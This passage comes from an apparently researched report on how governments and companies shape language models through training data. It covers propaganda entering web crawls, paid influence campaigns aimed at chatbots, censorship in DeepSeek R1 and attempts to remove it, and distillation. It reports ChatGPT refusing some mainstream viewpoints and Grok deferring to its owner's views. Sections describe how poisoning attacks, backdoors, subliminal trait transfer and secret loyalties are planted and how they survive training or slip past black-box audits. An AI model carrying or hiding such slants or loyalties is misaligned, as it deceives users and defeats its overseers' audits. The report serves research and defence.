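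This is much stronger evidence than a chatbot's citation that the story was in the training data, because the model had no web search. It doesn't show that the model would present the story as true or repeat it when a user asks about the laboratories. DFRLab writes that training data "has already been compromised". That is fair if it means some propaganda got in, but DFRLab did not test whether this changed the model's answers.

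Getting pages into the archive also doesn't guarantee that a model will reproduce them. Common Crawl saved nearly 10,000 pages from Reliable Russian News, part of a Russian operation called Doppelgänger, but the lab could not get the model to reproduce any of their text. Many articles from Glassbridge, a network of sites run by Chinese public relations companies, did not reach the archive. Their pages load the text with JavaScript code, which Common Crawl's software does not run, so the archive saved empty pages. Press releases on the same network loaded normally, and the model reproduced one from China's state broadcaster almost exactly.

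Propaganda might also arrive through sources that curators trust. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found Pravda sites among the sources cited on Wikipedia. A curator who blocks every Pravda domain but includes Wikipedia could still take in a claim that a Wikipedia editor had copied from a Pravda site.

### Israeli-funded text for chatbots

The clearest documentary evidence of a government paying for text to influence chatbots concerns Israel. Some of the contracts are public because American law requires people who work for foreign governments to register certain activities.

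Israel hired Clock Tower X, a company run by Donald Trump's former campaign manager Brad Parscale. Responsible Statecraft reported a $6 million contract that promised "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". Drop Site's *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (2026) later put the value at $46.5 million and described hundreds of blog posts, including one that cast doubt on the Israeli military's killing of a five-year-old Palestinian girl. Most of the sites had only a few hundred visitors a month. The Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT* notes that the work was more open than many influence campaigns.

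The contract and its purpose are documented, but the effect is less certain. Parscale's team told Axios it was "seeing success" but gave no data. According to SecurityLab's *Чат-ботам готовят «нужную» картину мира* (2026), an article on a Russian security news site, Common Crawl saved pages from the company's ten sites 912 times between January and June 2026. Perplexity, Copilot and Gemini also cited the sites in separate tests. The saved pages are available for training, and the citations concern retrieval, but neither shows that a model has learned from the posts.

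A second operation, the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, published 124 reports totalling more than 560,000 words in nine days. SecurityLab reports that most titles were questions a person might ask a chatbot and that its website listed no staff. Gizmodo's *Israel Seeds Internet With Articles From Opaque Group to Influence AI Chatbots* describes a file that makes the institute's site easier for language models to read.

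The link to Israel is documented here too. A company called Piro registered as an agent working for the Israeli government's advertising agency through the advertising group Havas. The US Justice Department's register contains a report by the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, *We Read the 36 Most-Watched Israel-Gaza Explainers* (2026). 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* reports a $100,000 invoice for two months of Piro's work. The institute says its sponsor does not choose topics or approve conclusions. There is no evidence that its reports have entered any model's training data. In one test, ChatGPT found several of them through web search but warned the user that the site's origins and funding were disputed.

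### China's accusations

Chinese officials treat poisoning as a threat to national security. In August 2025, the Ministry of State Security warned that false text making up 0.01% of training data could increase harmful outputs by 11.2% (Zou, 2025, *Polluted data poses risk to AI safety, ministry says*). The China Daily article attributes these figures only to "research" without naming a study, though they resemble results from the medical experiments by Alber and colleagues. The risk is plausible, but the ministry's warning did not identify an attacker or a poisoned corpus.

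Zou quotes Zhang Xi, an academic at the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, who said that adversaries plant content contrary to core socialist values. Zhang gave the example of foreign models that produced separatist text about Tibet. But his example includes no evidence that anyone planted the material, and a foreign model could produce such text because its developers trained it on ordinary books and newspapers that China bans.

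Zhang also called for national data platforms, so the alleged threat becomes an argument for a state-controlled corpus. The threat may still be real, but this gives Chinese officials a reason to describe unwelcome foreign text as poison.

Chinese state media often use the word for commercial manipulation too. China Media Project (2026) describes a state television demonstration in which an industry insider invented a smartwatch called the Apollo-9 and published fake reviews of it. Within hours, a popular chatbot was recommending the watch. This was too fast to have come from retraining the model, so the chatbot almost certainly picked up the reviews through retrieval. Companies openly sell this kind of manipulation, and one told the broadcaster that it had more than 200 clients.

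Official warnings broadened in April 2026. Global Times' *China’s state security authorities warn of AI-enabled data poisoning risks* (2026) attributed one warning to the security authorities, and OECD's *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China* (2026), an AI-generated database entry, summarised claims of a covert poisoning industry and foreign interference. The commercial trade is well documented, but the foreign interference remains an allegation.

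In China Military Online's *Beware of "data poisoning" by Japanese right-wing forces* (October 2026), Lu Hao of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences accuses Japanese right-wing groups of feeding falsified material about the Second World War into leading models. The article refers to "multiple sources" but doesn't name a dataset, a planted document or a test of any model.

Lu also accuses the Japanese government of limiting the main corpus of Gennai, an AI system for officials, to material from May 1947 onwards. This would leave out the war and much of the postwar Tokyo trials. If the claim is accurate, the omission could distort what officials learn about history, and historians should object. But the government would be curating its own system rather than poisoning it, because the developer chose the dates.

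### Data as a military target

Armed forces have a stronger motive to corrupt a rival's data than most propagandists do. *The Data Is the Target* (Bresnick and Probasco, 2026) argues that the spread of AI analysis makes data corruption a possible military strategy. In the Iran conflict, for example, American forces have used the Maven Smart System to help decide what to target. The Russian, Chinese and Israeli militaries are bringing in decision-support systems of their own. An attacker who could make such a system misinterpret its data might not need to destroy it.

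Data poisoning can also target images. *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon*, from West Point's Lieber Institute, which studies the law of war, gives the example of a reconnaissance model that misinterprets a battlefield because its training data contained corrupted images of terrain. The article considers how the United States might covertly make its rivals' AI less reliable, and says the country must expect others to try the same. It discusses strategy and law, and does not document an operation.

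Carlini and colleagues made a model misclassify a chosen picture by changing very few training images, which gives some support to the technical part of this argument. However, they used public image collections, and a military would presumably keep much of its own imagery secret. An attacker might have to recruit an insider, compromise a contractor or find out which public data the military also uses. Poisoning public data could harm civilians too, because a map altered to mislead an army's model could also mislead the rescue services that rely on it.

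## Does the influence survive further training and pass to other models?

After pretraining a model, developers post-train it, and others may then adapt it, compress it or train new models on its answers. Any of these steps could weaken the influence of a state-curated or poisoned corpus, and some could pass that influence to models whose developers never used the corpus.

### Does post-training remove planted behaviour?

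In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models with about 600 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them from a simulated attacker. They then trained the models as chatbots, using sample answers and preference training, in which a model learns to favour the better of two answers. Three of the four planted behaviours survived this further training.

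| Planted behaviour | Needs a trigger? | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Write gibberish | Yes | Survived, in up to 100% of answers |
| Repeat a private prompt | Yes | Survived, most clearly in larger models |
| Comply with harmful requests | Yes | Did not measurably survive, though the trigger still made many answers incoherent |
| Prefer one product, or get a factual comparison wrong | No | Survived as a consistent bias |

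The team tested smaller amounts of poison only for the gibberish attack, which still survived when the attacker had written 0.001% of the training text, or about a million tokens. The last behaviour in the table is the closest to propaganda. One post-trained model still said that Texas is smaller than California and made up areas for both states.

The poison was written as conversations between a user and an assistant, which helped it carry over to a chatbot. Propaganda articles look quite different and might be less likely to survive further training. The models had also trained on only about 5% as much data as the original models of the same design.

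Safety training may have removed the third behaviour because it includes many harmful requests followed by refusals, which directly contradict the poison. Ordinary post-training examples rarely mention a secret trigger or the size of Texas, so they contain little that contradicts the other behaviours. Zhang and colleagues suggest another explanation, that their models were too weak to learn to write coherent harmful answers.

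*Sleeper Agents*, an earlier paper by Hubinger and colleagues from 2024, found that safety training could fail to remove a backdoor. But the researchers planted the backdoor by fine-tuning a pretrained model on a large amount of malicious data. An outsider who can only add pages to a web crawl has much less control over the training.

Later results are mixed. Souly and colleagues found that further pretraining on clean text did little to remove their backdoors, but fine-tuning on examples of safe behaviour nearly eliminated one in a model with 6.9 billion parameters. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), an attacker who corrupted 90 of a chatbot's 4,500 refusal examples (2%) could plant a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time. Preference training on clean data disabled a backdoor of this kind. But the agents that Hu and colleagues trained still issued the attacker's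 command after several stages of training on clean data.

These experiments differ too much to give a single survival rate. Post-training seems to remove planted behaviour best when its examples counter that behaviour, and may otherwise leave it in place. The language of the examples probably matters too, since the slant from scripted Chinese news shrank when Waight and colleagues translated their post-training examples into Chinese. A general set of helpful answers would probably not correct what a model had learned about the Torvanian dam, because none of them would mention the dam.

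### Can developers train censorship out?

A developer who knows which subjects to correct can remove more of the influence. DeepSeek published the weights of R1, so anyone with enough computing power could try to remove its censorship. The search company Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics, assembled 40,000 prompts about them in several languages, and used them to post-train a version called R1 1776. Perplexity claims on the model's page, *R1 1776*, that this removed the censorship without harming the model's reasoning.

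An outside test in English supports the first claim. Naseh and colleagues gave R1 1776 the 10,030 questions that R1 had censored and found no censored answers. They also prompted the original R1 to begin its usual reasoning and compared its answers with R1 1776's. Two AI judges more often rated the original's answers as more accurate, GPT-4.1 in 58% of comparisons and OpenAI's o3 in 62.5%. In one case, GPT-4.1 flagged an error in R1 1776's answer, which described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests. The AI judges could be mistaken, but their ratings are a reminder that uncensored answers may still be inaccurate.

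Microsoft later used more than ten times as many examples, with about 350,000 in several languages on topics with reported biases and another 110,000 on safety. Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1* describes a test of 3,300 prompts in 11 languages, in which the new model responded to 99.3%. The page says the model "blocked" them, which is evidently a mistake. R1 1776 did equally well on this measure, but its answers were less relevant. Microsoft also found that R1 1776 had become significantly worse at a Chinese-language mathematics test, despite Perplexity's claim about reasoning. Microsoft warns that its own model may retain some of R1's biases.

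Refusals can return when a model is prompted in a different language. An independent developer gave several models 50 requests critical of the Chinese government, such as a request for an essay about internet censorship. According to BusinessGhana's *AI's answers on China differ depending on the language, analysis finds*, R1 1776 refused many of them in Chinese. This is hard to reconcile with its near-perfect score in Microsoft's test, unless the type of request matters. A model that answers a question about censorship might still refuse to write an essay criticizing it.

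Compression can also bring refusals back. Many users run large models in quantised form, which stores each weight less precisely to save memory. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated search for topics that models refuse to discuss. A 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776 largely avoided such refusals, but an eight-bit version refused subjects that are sensitive for the Chinese Communist Party. A plausible explanation is that Perplexity's training had changed the weights only slightly and the rounding undid part of the change. Hugging Face lists 12 quantised versions of the full-size R1 1776, so a test of the original may be a poor guide to the copy a user runs.

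The Spanish company Multiverse Computing (2025) reports the opposite result from its own compression method, which it says removed R1's censorship. Futurism's *AI Uncensored* reports that the method made the model 55% smaller. Multiverse sells this technology, so its claim needs independent testing. The two results are compatible, however, because rounding changes all the weights indiscriminately, whereas Multiverse says it targeted the censorship. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) concludes from attempts like these that R1's censorship is neither a superficial layer that can be removed cleanly nor a permanent part of the model.

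### Withheld knowledge and missing knowledge

Retraining R1 worked because the model had already learned a good deal about the forbidden subjects. Microsoft even used R1 to write the reasoning and answers for the retraining examples, which a model never trained on the relevant text could not have done.

In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) looked for withheld knowledge in Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. They chose 90 questions that the model tended to answer badly, on subjects such as Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs, and compiled more than 1,500 correct facts from an uncensored model's answers. They asked Qwen each question ten times, and it often gave false answers but sometimes gave correct ones. It is unlikely to have produced specific facts by luck, so it must have learned them.

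Several methods drew out more of this knowledge. The team had the model continue plain text outside its usual chat format, showed it examples of truthful answers, or trained it to be honest about unrelated subjects. The most effective methods also worked on larger models, including R1. None of the methods eliminated false answers.

To restore missing knowledge, a developer has to find the documents and train on them. Suppose a Torvanian model learned from the newspapers that blamed the minister for the dam failure, and its developer then taught it to avoid the subject. Training on a few thousand examples might be enough to undo that. If the ministry had left those newspapers out of the corpus, the same examples would encourage the model to answer confidently about something it had never learned.

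An auditor can't always tell whether a model lacks a piece of knowledge or has been trained to suppress it. One correct answer in ten is good evidence that the model has the knowledge, but ten wrong answers could mean either that it doesn't or that the suppression was thorough.

A model can also answer every question and still favour the official view. Perplexity tested for evasive and overly sanitised answers, and Microsoft tested whether answers were relevant. A full, relevant answer with a subtle slant from pretraining could pass either test.

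### National models built on foreign weights

A country can adapt someone else's model instead of paying for pretraining. Singapore does this with SEA-LION, a model for Southeast Asian languages. The minister Tan (2025) says in *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025* that it is one of two national language models in a S$70 million programme.

In November 2025, the national programme AI Singapore moved SEA-LION from Meta's models to Qwen3-32B, the model in which Casademunt and colleagues found withheld knowledge. According to TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025), Alibaba had trained Qwen3-32B on 36 trillion tokens, and the new SEA-LION added 100 billion in Southeast Asian languages. That is less than 0.3% of the original amount. Alibaba also provided technical support, and AI Singapore supplied regional data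 and ran the evaluation. Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba's Qwen Powers AI Singapore's latest LLM* (2025) presents the aim as meeting the region's linguistic, cultural and commercial needs. A later version, AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, adds post-training in English and regional languages to the newer Qwen3.6-27B.

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether SEA-LION inherited Qwen's censorship. SEA-LION could easily have inherited it, because training on more Thai or Malay text would improve the model's use of those languages without necessarily contradicting what Qwen had learned about Taiwan. The additional training could also have accidentally weakened some refusals. AI Singapore could test this fairly cheaply by asking SEA-LION and the original Qwen model the same sensitive questions in each language.

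Inherited censorship could affect answers about other countries as well as China. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from the Bratislava think tank CEIAS, tested four Chinese models with 40 questions about each of 37 countries and territories. When asked in English about a country's policy on Taiwan, Qwen 3.5 replaced much or all of the answer with material about China 86% of the time. Across the ten most sensitive topics, it did so about 14% of the time in both English and Mandarin, while Kimi K2.5 did so 41% of the time in English and 83% in Mandarin.

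The researcher asked each question only once per language, used Claude to score the answers, and reached the models through a service whose providers may add their own instructions. So the results can't show how much of the behaviour is in the weights that another developer would download. But they give a government a reason to check, because officials in Vietnam or Malaysia would need a model that can state their country's position on the South China Sea.

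### What distillation passes on

Influence can also pass from a teacher model to a student through distillation. DeepSeek used R1 as the teacher for six smaller Qwen and Llama models, which it trained on about 800,000 examples. Very little of R1's censorship seemed to carry over. Naseh and colleagues found that the students censored only 0.15% to 0.30% of the 10,030 questions, and most of the censored questions were about Tiananmen.

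Other tests found more censorship. Rager and colleagues reported that the largest student, built on Llama, refused to criticize the Communist Party and often skipped its reasoning, as R1 does. *Steering the CensorShip* (2025) describes a student built on Qwen that also skipped its reasoning. Casademunt and colleagues found that the Llama student gave false answers significantly less often than R1, possibly because Llama itself is uncensored. These tests used different questions and definitions, but together they suggest that distillation weakened R1's censorship without removing it.

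In the experiment where 30 censored answers made a Qwen model avoid Taiwan, the model also censored more questions about other sensitive subjects and answered some science questions without its usual reasoning. The choice of examples also mattered. Ten blunt refusals led the model to censor 98.5% of new questions about Taiwan, compared with 82% for ten randomly chosen stock answers. A developer can reduce the risk of passing on censorship by checking the teacher model's answers for political content before training on them.

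### Subliminal learning

Removing the visible political content may not remove the influence. The German-language backdoor that Clarke and colleagues planted with number lists relied on subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a trait from seemingly unrelated data. Cloud and colleagues, who discovered the effect, instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They filtered out everything except the numbers and trained a student on the lists, and the student came to prefer owls too.

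The preference passed from teacher to student only when they shared a starting model. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that it did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

A simplified calculation shows why the starting weights matter. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same weights, and training the teacher to love owls moves its weights by a small amount *d*. On any prompt, the two models' outputs now differ by about *Jd*, where *J* is a table of how strongly each output responds to each weight. If the student takes a small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move in the direction *J*ᵀ*Jd*. The overlap between this direction and *d* is *d*ᵀ*J*ᵀ*Jd* = |*Jd*|², which is never negative. Imitating the teacher on any subject, even lists of numbers, therefore tends to move the student's weights the way the teacher's moved.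 A student with different starting weights has a different *J*, so the overlap is no longer guaranteed to be non-negative.

Transfer can still happen without the guarantee. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained thousands of students from small Pythia models and counted how many favoured the teacher's animal more than every comparison student did. When the teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students did, and their probability of naming the animal typically rose by 35.3 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and had seen their training data in a different order, 19% did, with a typical rise of 0.8 points. In a few students, the probability rose much more, by up to 61 points.

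The hidden signal can be quite simple. The same researchers replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that appeared at the same frequencies, and Pythia students trained on these still acquired 40% to 92% of the original preference. The teacher's preference for an animal had apparently changed how often it wrote certain numbers, and the students picked up the preference from those frequencies.

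The effect can also be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it appeared when they trained a small add-on to the model's weights (a LoRA) but vanished when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues dispute this, because they did get transfer by training all the weights of a Pythia model. The effect also weakened when the model's standing instructions changed. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, a student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers with the same instructions as in training, and in 12.9% with none. The rate before training was 8.9%.

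Early experiments used simple traits such as favourite animals and trees, a limitation Nature Asia notes in its summary of Cloud and colleagues' work. Dubiński and colleagues tried something closer to a political backdoor. They trained a teacher model to answer in French when a prompt contained a woman's name, then trained a student model on number lists from the teacher that contained no names or French. The student answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and for none of those with men's names. To strengthen the effect, they trained the student on the probabilities the teacher gave to possible next tokens and limited which weights could change.

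None of these experiments passed on a slant toward a government. But a company could easily meet the main condition by using one Qwen model to write mathematics exercises for another from the same base. A filter that deleted every political statement might miss the teacher's influence, though a closer examination of the exercises might still find it. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), researchers approximately recovered a teacher's hidden instructions from the training data it generated, even when students had not picked up the trait.

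### Which influences are hardest to reverse?

Open refusals are the easiest to reverse because a developer can see them and check whether they are gone, but outsiders can retrain a model only if they can get its weights. Gaps left by missing documents are likely to be the hardest to fix. A slant in otherwise complete answers, a backdoor, or a trait passed on through unrelated data is more likely than a refusal to go unnoticed.

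| Influence | What might reverse it | Why it could persist |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals and stock answers | Tens or hundreds of thousands of corrective examples | They may return in another language or a compressed copy |
| A slant from pretraining | Examples on the affected subjects, in the affected languages | Tests for refusal don't detect it |
| Missing knowledge | Finding the documents and training on them | The documents may be secret or lost |
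| A backdoor | Clean post-training, in some experiments | A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't easily check that it has gone |
| A trait from unrelated data | A teacher with a different starting model, which usually weakens the effect | Filters that look for political content can miss it |

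## Is curation by a state more dangerous than curation by a company?

A gap in a model's knowledge is equally hard to repair whether a government or a company left the documents out. People who worry more about governments argue that a government can also make developers use its corpus, punish them for using anything else, influence what people publish online, and perhaps stay in power longer because of what the resulting models write. The evidence for these four claims is uneven.

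### The case for greater danger

A government could order AI developers to train on its data, which no company can make its competitors do, but no government appears to have gone that far. China's rules limit what a training corpus may contain but don't require every developer to use an official one. Zheng and Yang, of Fudan University in Shanghai, describe national policies that encourage the use of public data for AI. The nearest thing to compulsion is the political condition on datasets in China's draft rule for companion chatbots.

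Many Chinese officials are not yet ready to supply such data. *Construction, Sharing and Opening of AI Public Corpora* (Wang, He and Zheng, 2026) studied local governments and found that their work on these corpora was at an early stage. Officials misunderstood what an AI corpus was, had little incentive to share one, lacked the skills to build one, and worried about security and compliance.

The evidence that governments punish alternative sources is better. China blocks Wikipedia, and its regulator reported that BaiChuan had dropped questionable data sources during an enforcement campaign. A company can refuse to license its archive to a rival, but it can't block a website for a whole country or jail an editor.

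The claim about shaping the web is also well supported, mainly by the work of Waight and colleagues on state-scripted news.

The claim about lasting power has the least evidence. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out the best-known version in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). In the past, anyone seizing power has needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, who could stop a coup by refusing to take part. If AI systems did their work, a leader would need far fewer people. The three researchers also describe the danger of secret loyalties. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* uses the term for a model that someone has intentionally made to advance a particular actor's interests, without disclosing this to its operators, auditors or users.

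A corpus that flatters a ruler would not by itself make a model secretly loyal to that ruler. *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* distinguishes subtly favouring an actor from strategically pursuing that actor's goals, and argues that the latter is harder to instil through training data alone. *AI Integrity* (2026) treats sophisticated loyalties as beyond the models of mid-2026, and plain bias as the least concerning threat because it is easy to detect. That seems too optimistic about bias, since a fluent answer that leaves out one fact can pass most tests.

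*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes Qwen models trained to favour a chosen actor under specific conditions. Auditors who could only question the models, and who had realistic amounts of information, failed to tell them from ordinary ones. Forethought had guessed in *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, a rough research note from January 2026, that such audits could probably catch a secret loyalty. It also expected poisoning to become catastrophic only with much more capable AI.

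This research applies to companies as well as states. The essay *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* ranks company leaders alongside state actors as the greatest concern, because senior executives have direct access to training systems and can bypass security.

Models that favour a government might also help it stay in power by making citizens less critical, and it could then keep curating the data. Experiments support the claim that training on official text leads models to give favourable answers, but nobody appears to have measured whether those answers help a government stay in office.

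### Companies have values too

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison of models' politics in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*. In late 2024, they asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in whichever of the United Nations' six official languages each model supported. In a new conversation, each model then read its own description and rated how positively the writer seemed to view the person. The first request resembled an ordinary user's question, so it gave no sign of a political test.

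Chinese models answering in Chinese rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists lower than American models answering in English did. But models from the same country also differed. Buyl and colleagues found that Google's Gemini was more favourable to figures associated with inclusion and sustainability, while xAI's Grok preferred those associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. In China, Baidu's model was more favourable to supporters of China and Russia than Alibaba's was, perhaps because Alibaba wants foreign customers.

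A country's language and laws can't fully explain differences between its own companies, so these results are good evidence that company choices matter. But the title goes beyond what the study shows, because the team did not measure what the creators believe or try to identify the causes. All the models are also now old.

Motoki et al. (2025) found that ChatGPT's values differed from those of the average American, and that it repeatedly refused to produce some mainstream viewpoints, citing concerns about misinformation and bias.

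A well-known episode from February 2024 shows how company influence can work. Google had tuned Gemini's image feature to show a range of people without allowing for requests where that made no sense, so it produced historically inaccurate pictures. Google paused the feature that month after public criticism, and President Trump's procurement order later used the pictures as an example.

In July 2025, users found that Grok 4 looked up the stated views of Elon Musk, its owner, before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and happened because the model could identify its maker. Earlier that year, an employee had instructed Grok to ignore sources that described Musk or Trump as spreading misinformation, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge with Grok*. xAI called that change unauthorised.

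The plan in the article's headline is more ambitious. Musk said that Grok would rewrite human knowledge, "adding missing information and deleting errors", and that xAI would then retrain the model on the result. This would give xAI about as much control over a corpus as a culture ministry could want. xAI doesn't disclose Grok's training data, as *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) notes, so outsiders can't tell how much of the plan the company carried out.

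Musk's company published a rewritten encyclopedia, Grokipedia, in October 2025. *What did Elon change?* (2025) found that its openly licensed articles were on average 90% similar to Wikipedia's. Grokipedia also cited the Nazi website Stormfront 42 times, while English Wikipedia never did. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), four AI judges rated more of Grokipedia's articles than Wikipedia's as biased. But *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) found no evidence that it favours the politicians Musk supported. Grokipedia portrayed liberals as further left and conservatives as further right than Wikipedia did, so an owner's project may distort politics without simply favouring the owner's side.

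A company can influence the public web in this way too. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Concern Grows as ChatGPT References Musk's Grokipedia in Factual Answers* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cited Grokipedia as a source of facts in tests by The Guardian.

### Do size, post-training and competition limit the danger?

Defenders of state curation can point out that an official corpus is a tiny part of a model's whole training mix, but it is often a much larger share of the text on a particular subject or in a small language. Developers may also give extra weight to text they trust. Wikipedia supplied only about 3 billion tokens to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, but made up 3% of its weighted training mix.

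Another reply is that post-training matters more than the corpus. *Personality testing of large language models* reports that Santurkar and colleagues found an especially strong liberal lean in early models tuned on human feedback. Comparisons of Chinese base models with their chatbots also suggest that post-training causes many refusals. But a government can write sample answers for post-training as well as supply archives, and People's Daily Online already does.

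Users can also change a model's apparent politics. *LLMs are ideological chameleons*, a study of Brazilian politics, found that models shifted toward whatever political identity the user declared. A curator's slant is therefore less fixed, although a sceptical user still can't get facts that were missing from the model's training.

Competition should help correct faults that customers can see. A developer whose chatbot refuses ordinary questions will lose customers to one whose chatbot answers them, if the law allows both. Competition does much less to correct a fluent answer that leaves out a fact, because customers don't notice the omission. It may even reward a slant that customers like.

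The strongest reply is that anyone can search a published government corpus for planted or one-sided text, while a company's private corpus is closed to outsiders. In the experiments on narrow loyalties, checking the training data reliably exposed planted examples that questioning the models had missed. However, inspection is better at finding additions than omissions, and many official collections are not fully public.

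### The positive case for a public corpus

Zheng and Yang argue that a public corpus is infrastructure, like roads or water. Government bodies produce the text in their ordinary work, and taxpayers have already paid for it. Large commercial platforms increasingly keep their data to themselves, so a small company or a university may need public text to build a model at all.

Their four tests are more demanding than a promise of free downloads:

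- Openness requires the curator to disclose who makes decisions, where the money and data come from, and which standards apply.
- Fairness requires wide access and attention to neglected needs, so that public money doesn't subsidise a few favoured companies.
- Shared creation gives companies, researchers and the public a part in building and supervising the corpus, with users' needs guiding later versions.
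- Legitimacy requires the content to agree with law, ethics and social values.

A curator who met the first three would be easier to hold to account than most AI companies. But openness here applies to the process and does not require publishing the corpus, so an outsider might read the rule for selecting newspapers and still be unable to check which ones the curator selected.

Legitimacy is the weakest test under an authoritarian government. If the state bans criticism of its leaders, a corpus that omits such criticism complies with the law. Zheng and Yang also see corpora as carriers of public values and want active positive guidance as well as the removal of harmful content. Many democracies would accept a corpus that reflected equality before the law, but the same test would allow a ministry to promote its own account of history. Someone whose account is missing could give feedback as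 a user, but none of the tests provides for an independent body that could order the curator to include it.

### One history corpus, two sets of rules

Suppose Torvania's culture ministry offers every developer a free history corpus of schoolbooks, land registers, court records and official inquiries. Without it, most models would know little about Torvanian history and might invent the rest. The corpus includes 300 documents about the 1994 dam failure, all blaming the rain. A private library has 200 newspaper articles that blame the minister.

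If using the ministry's corpus is voluntary, one developer might add the library's articles to it, so that official documents make up 60% of its training text about the dam. Another might use only the ministry's corpus. A student who asked both models would get different answers and might look further. A historian could compare the published corpus with the library's catalogue and report what was missing. Even if the ministry ignored the report, developers could act on it.

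The ministry has considerable influence even if no one is required to use its corpus. Scanning and licensing old newspapers costs money that a foreign company may not want to spend. If every developer uses only the free corpus, the ministry's version will dominate.

The effect of compulsory use depends on what the law requires. A law that only required developers to include the corpus would leave the official share at 60% for anyone who also used the newspapers. If developers had to include the corpus four times, the official share would rise to 1,200 of 1,400 documents, or 86%. A ban on text that contradicts official inquiries would raise it to 100% in every model that complied.

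The ban would also make the omission harder to notice. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* proposes having models from different companies check one another, because someone who corrupts one company's model probably hasn't corrupted all the others. A compulsory corpus would undermine this check because every model would learn from the same incomplete record. The student would get the same answer from several chatbots and reasonably take it as confirmation.

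Official history can also outlast the government that commissioned it. Prospect traces material from the Great Soviet Encyclopedia to Ruwiki, a pro-Russian version of Wikipedia. The encyclopedia first appeared in 1926 and aimed to show the superiority of socialist culture. After the Soviet Union fell, it became the Great Russian Encyclopedia, which has since supplied text for Ruwiki. Similarly, if the Torvanian law were repealed, the trained models and any datasets made from their answers would remain.

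Suppose one company runs nearly all of Torvania's chatbots, and its owner privately rewrites the country's history in the training data. That arrangement would probably be more dangerous than the ministry's voluntary corpus, even though no law requires anyone to use the company's model.

| Condition | Ministry's corpus, voluntary | Ministry's corpus, compulsory | Dominant company's private corpus |
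|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsion | Developers can decline it | The law requires it | Users can leave, in principle |
| Secrecy | Outsiders can read it | Outsiders can read it | Outsiders cannot read it |
| Lack of alternatives | Other text exists, at a cost | The law may ban other text | Few other models know the language |
| Lack of appeal | Critics can persuade developers instead | Critics need the ministry or a court to agree | Critics need the company to agree |

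These conditions matter more than whether the curator is a ministry or a company. But a government can create all four by law, while a company usually needs a dominant market position or a government's help. That is a good reason to fear a state with few limits on its power more than a company. In a democracy, courts, elections and freedom-of-information laws can let people challenge a ministry in ways they could not challenge a company. Those protections don't work automatically, as the unlogged edits to American health data showed.

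Secrecy makes the other conditions harder to fix. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that regulation, market pressure and public scrutiny may deal with an open loyalty, such as one written into a model's published rules, but don't work on a hidden one. Customers could avoid a chatbot that openly followed the ministry's version of history, as long as they had an alternative.

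For similar reasons, Buyl and colleagues warn against laws that try to enforce neutrality, because officials could abuse such a vague standard. They suggest requiring transparency about design choices and preventing a few models from dominating. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* advises governments to buy AI from several companies and to get their testing tools from independent sources. Buying from several companies would help much less if a law required them all to train on the same version of history.

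## Can provenance records show who made and changed a corpus?

Provenance records can show who signed a corpus and whether it has changed since, but not whether the text is true or balanced. They work best against outsiders who tamper with a national corpus and much less well against the government that built it.

### Hashes, manifests and logs

A cryptographic hash is a short code that a program computes from a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 256-bit code from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash. Changing even one comma gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that matches the first one's hash. Anyone with a trustworthy copy of the hash can check that a downloaded file is identical to the original.

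A manifest lists the files in a corpus and their hashes. The curator signs it using a private key, which is a secret number, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An attacker who alters a file can compute a new hash for it, but can't sign a new manifest without the private key. This check is reliable only if users get the public key from somewhere the attacker doesn't control.

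A version log records each change, its date and who made it. If every entry contains the hash of the previous entry, changing an old entry breaks the chain after it. The log's owner could still recompute the whole chain, so outsiders need to keep their own copies of the latest hash.

For a large collection, the curator can use a hash tree. Torvania's culture ministry would hash each of the 20 million documents in its corpus, then join the hashes in pairs and hash each pair:

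*h*(parent) = *H*(*h*(left) ‖ *h*(right))

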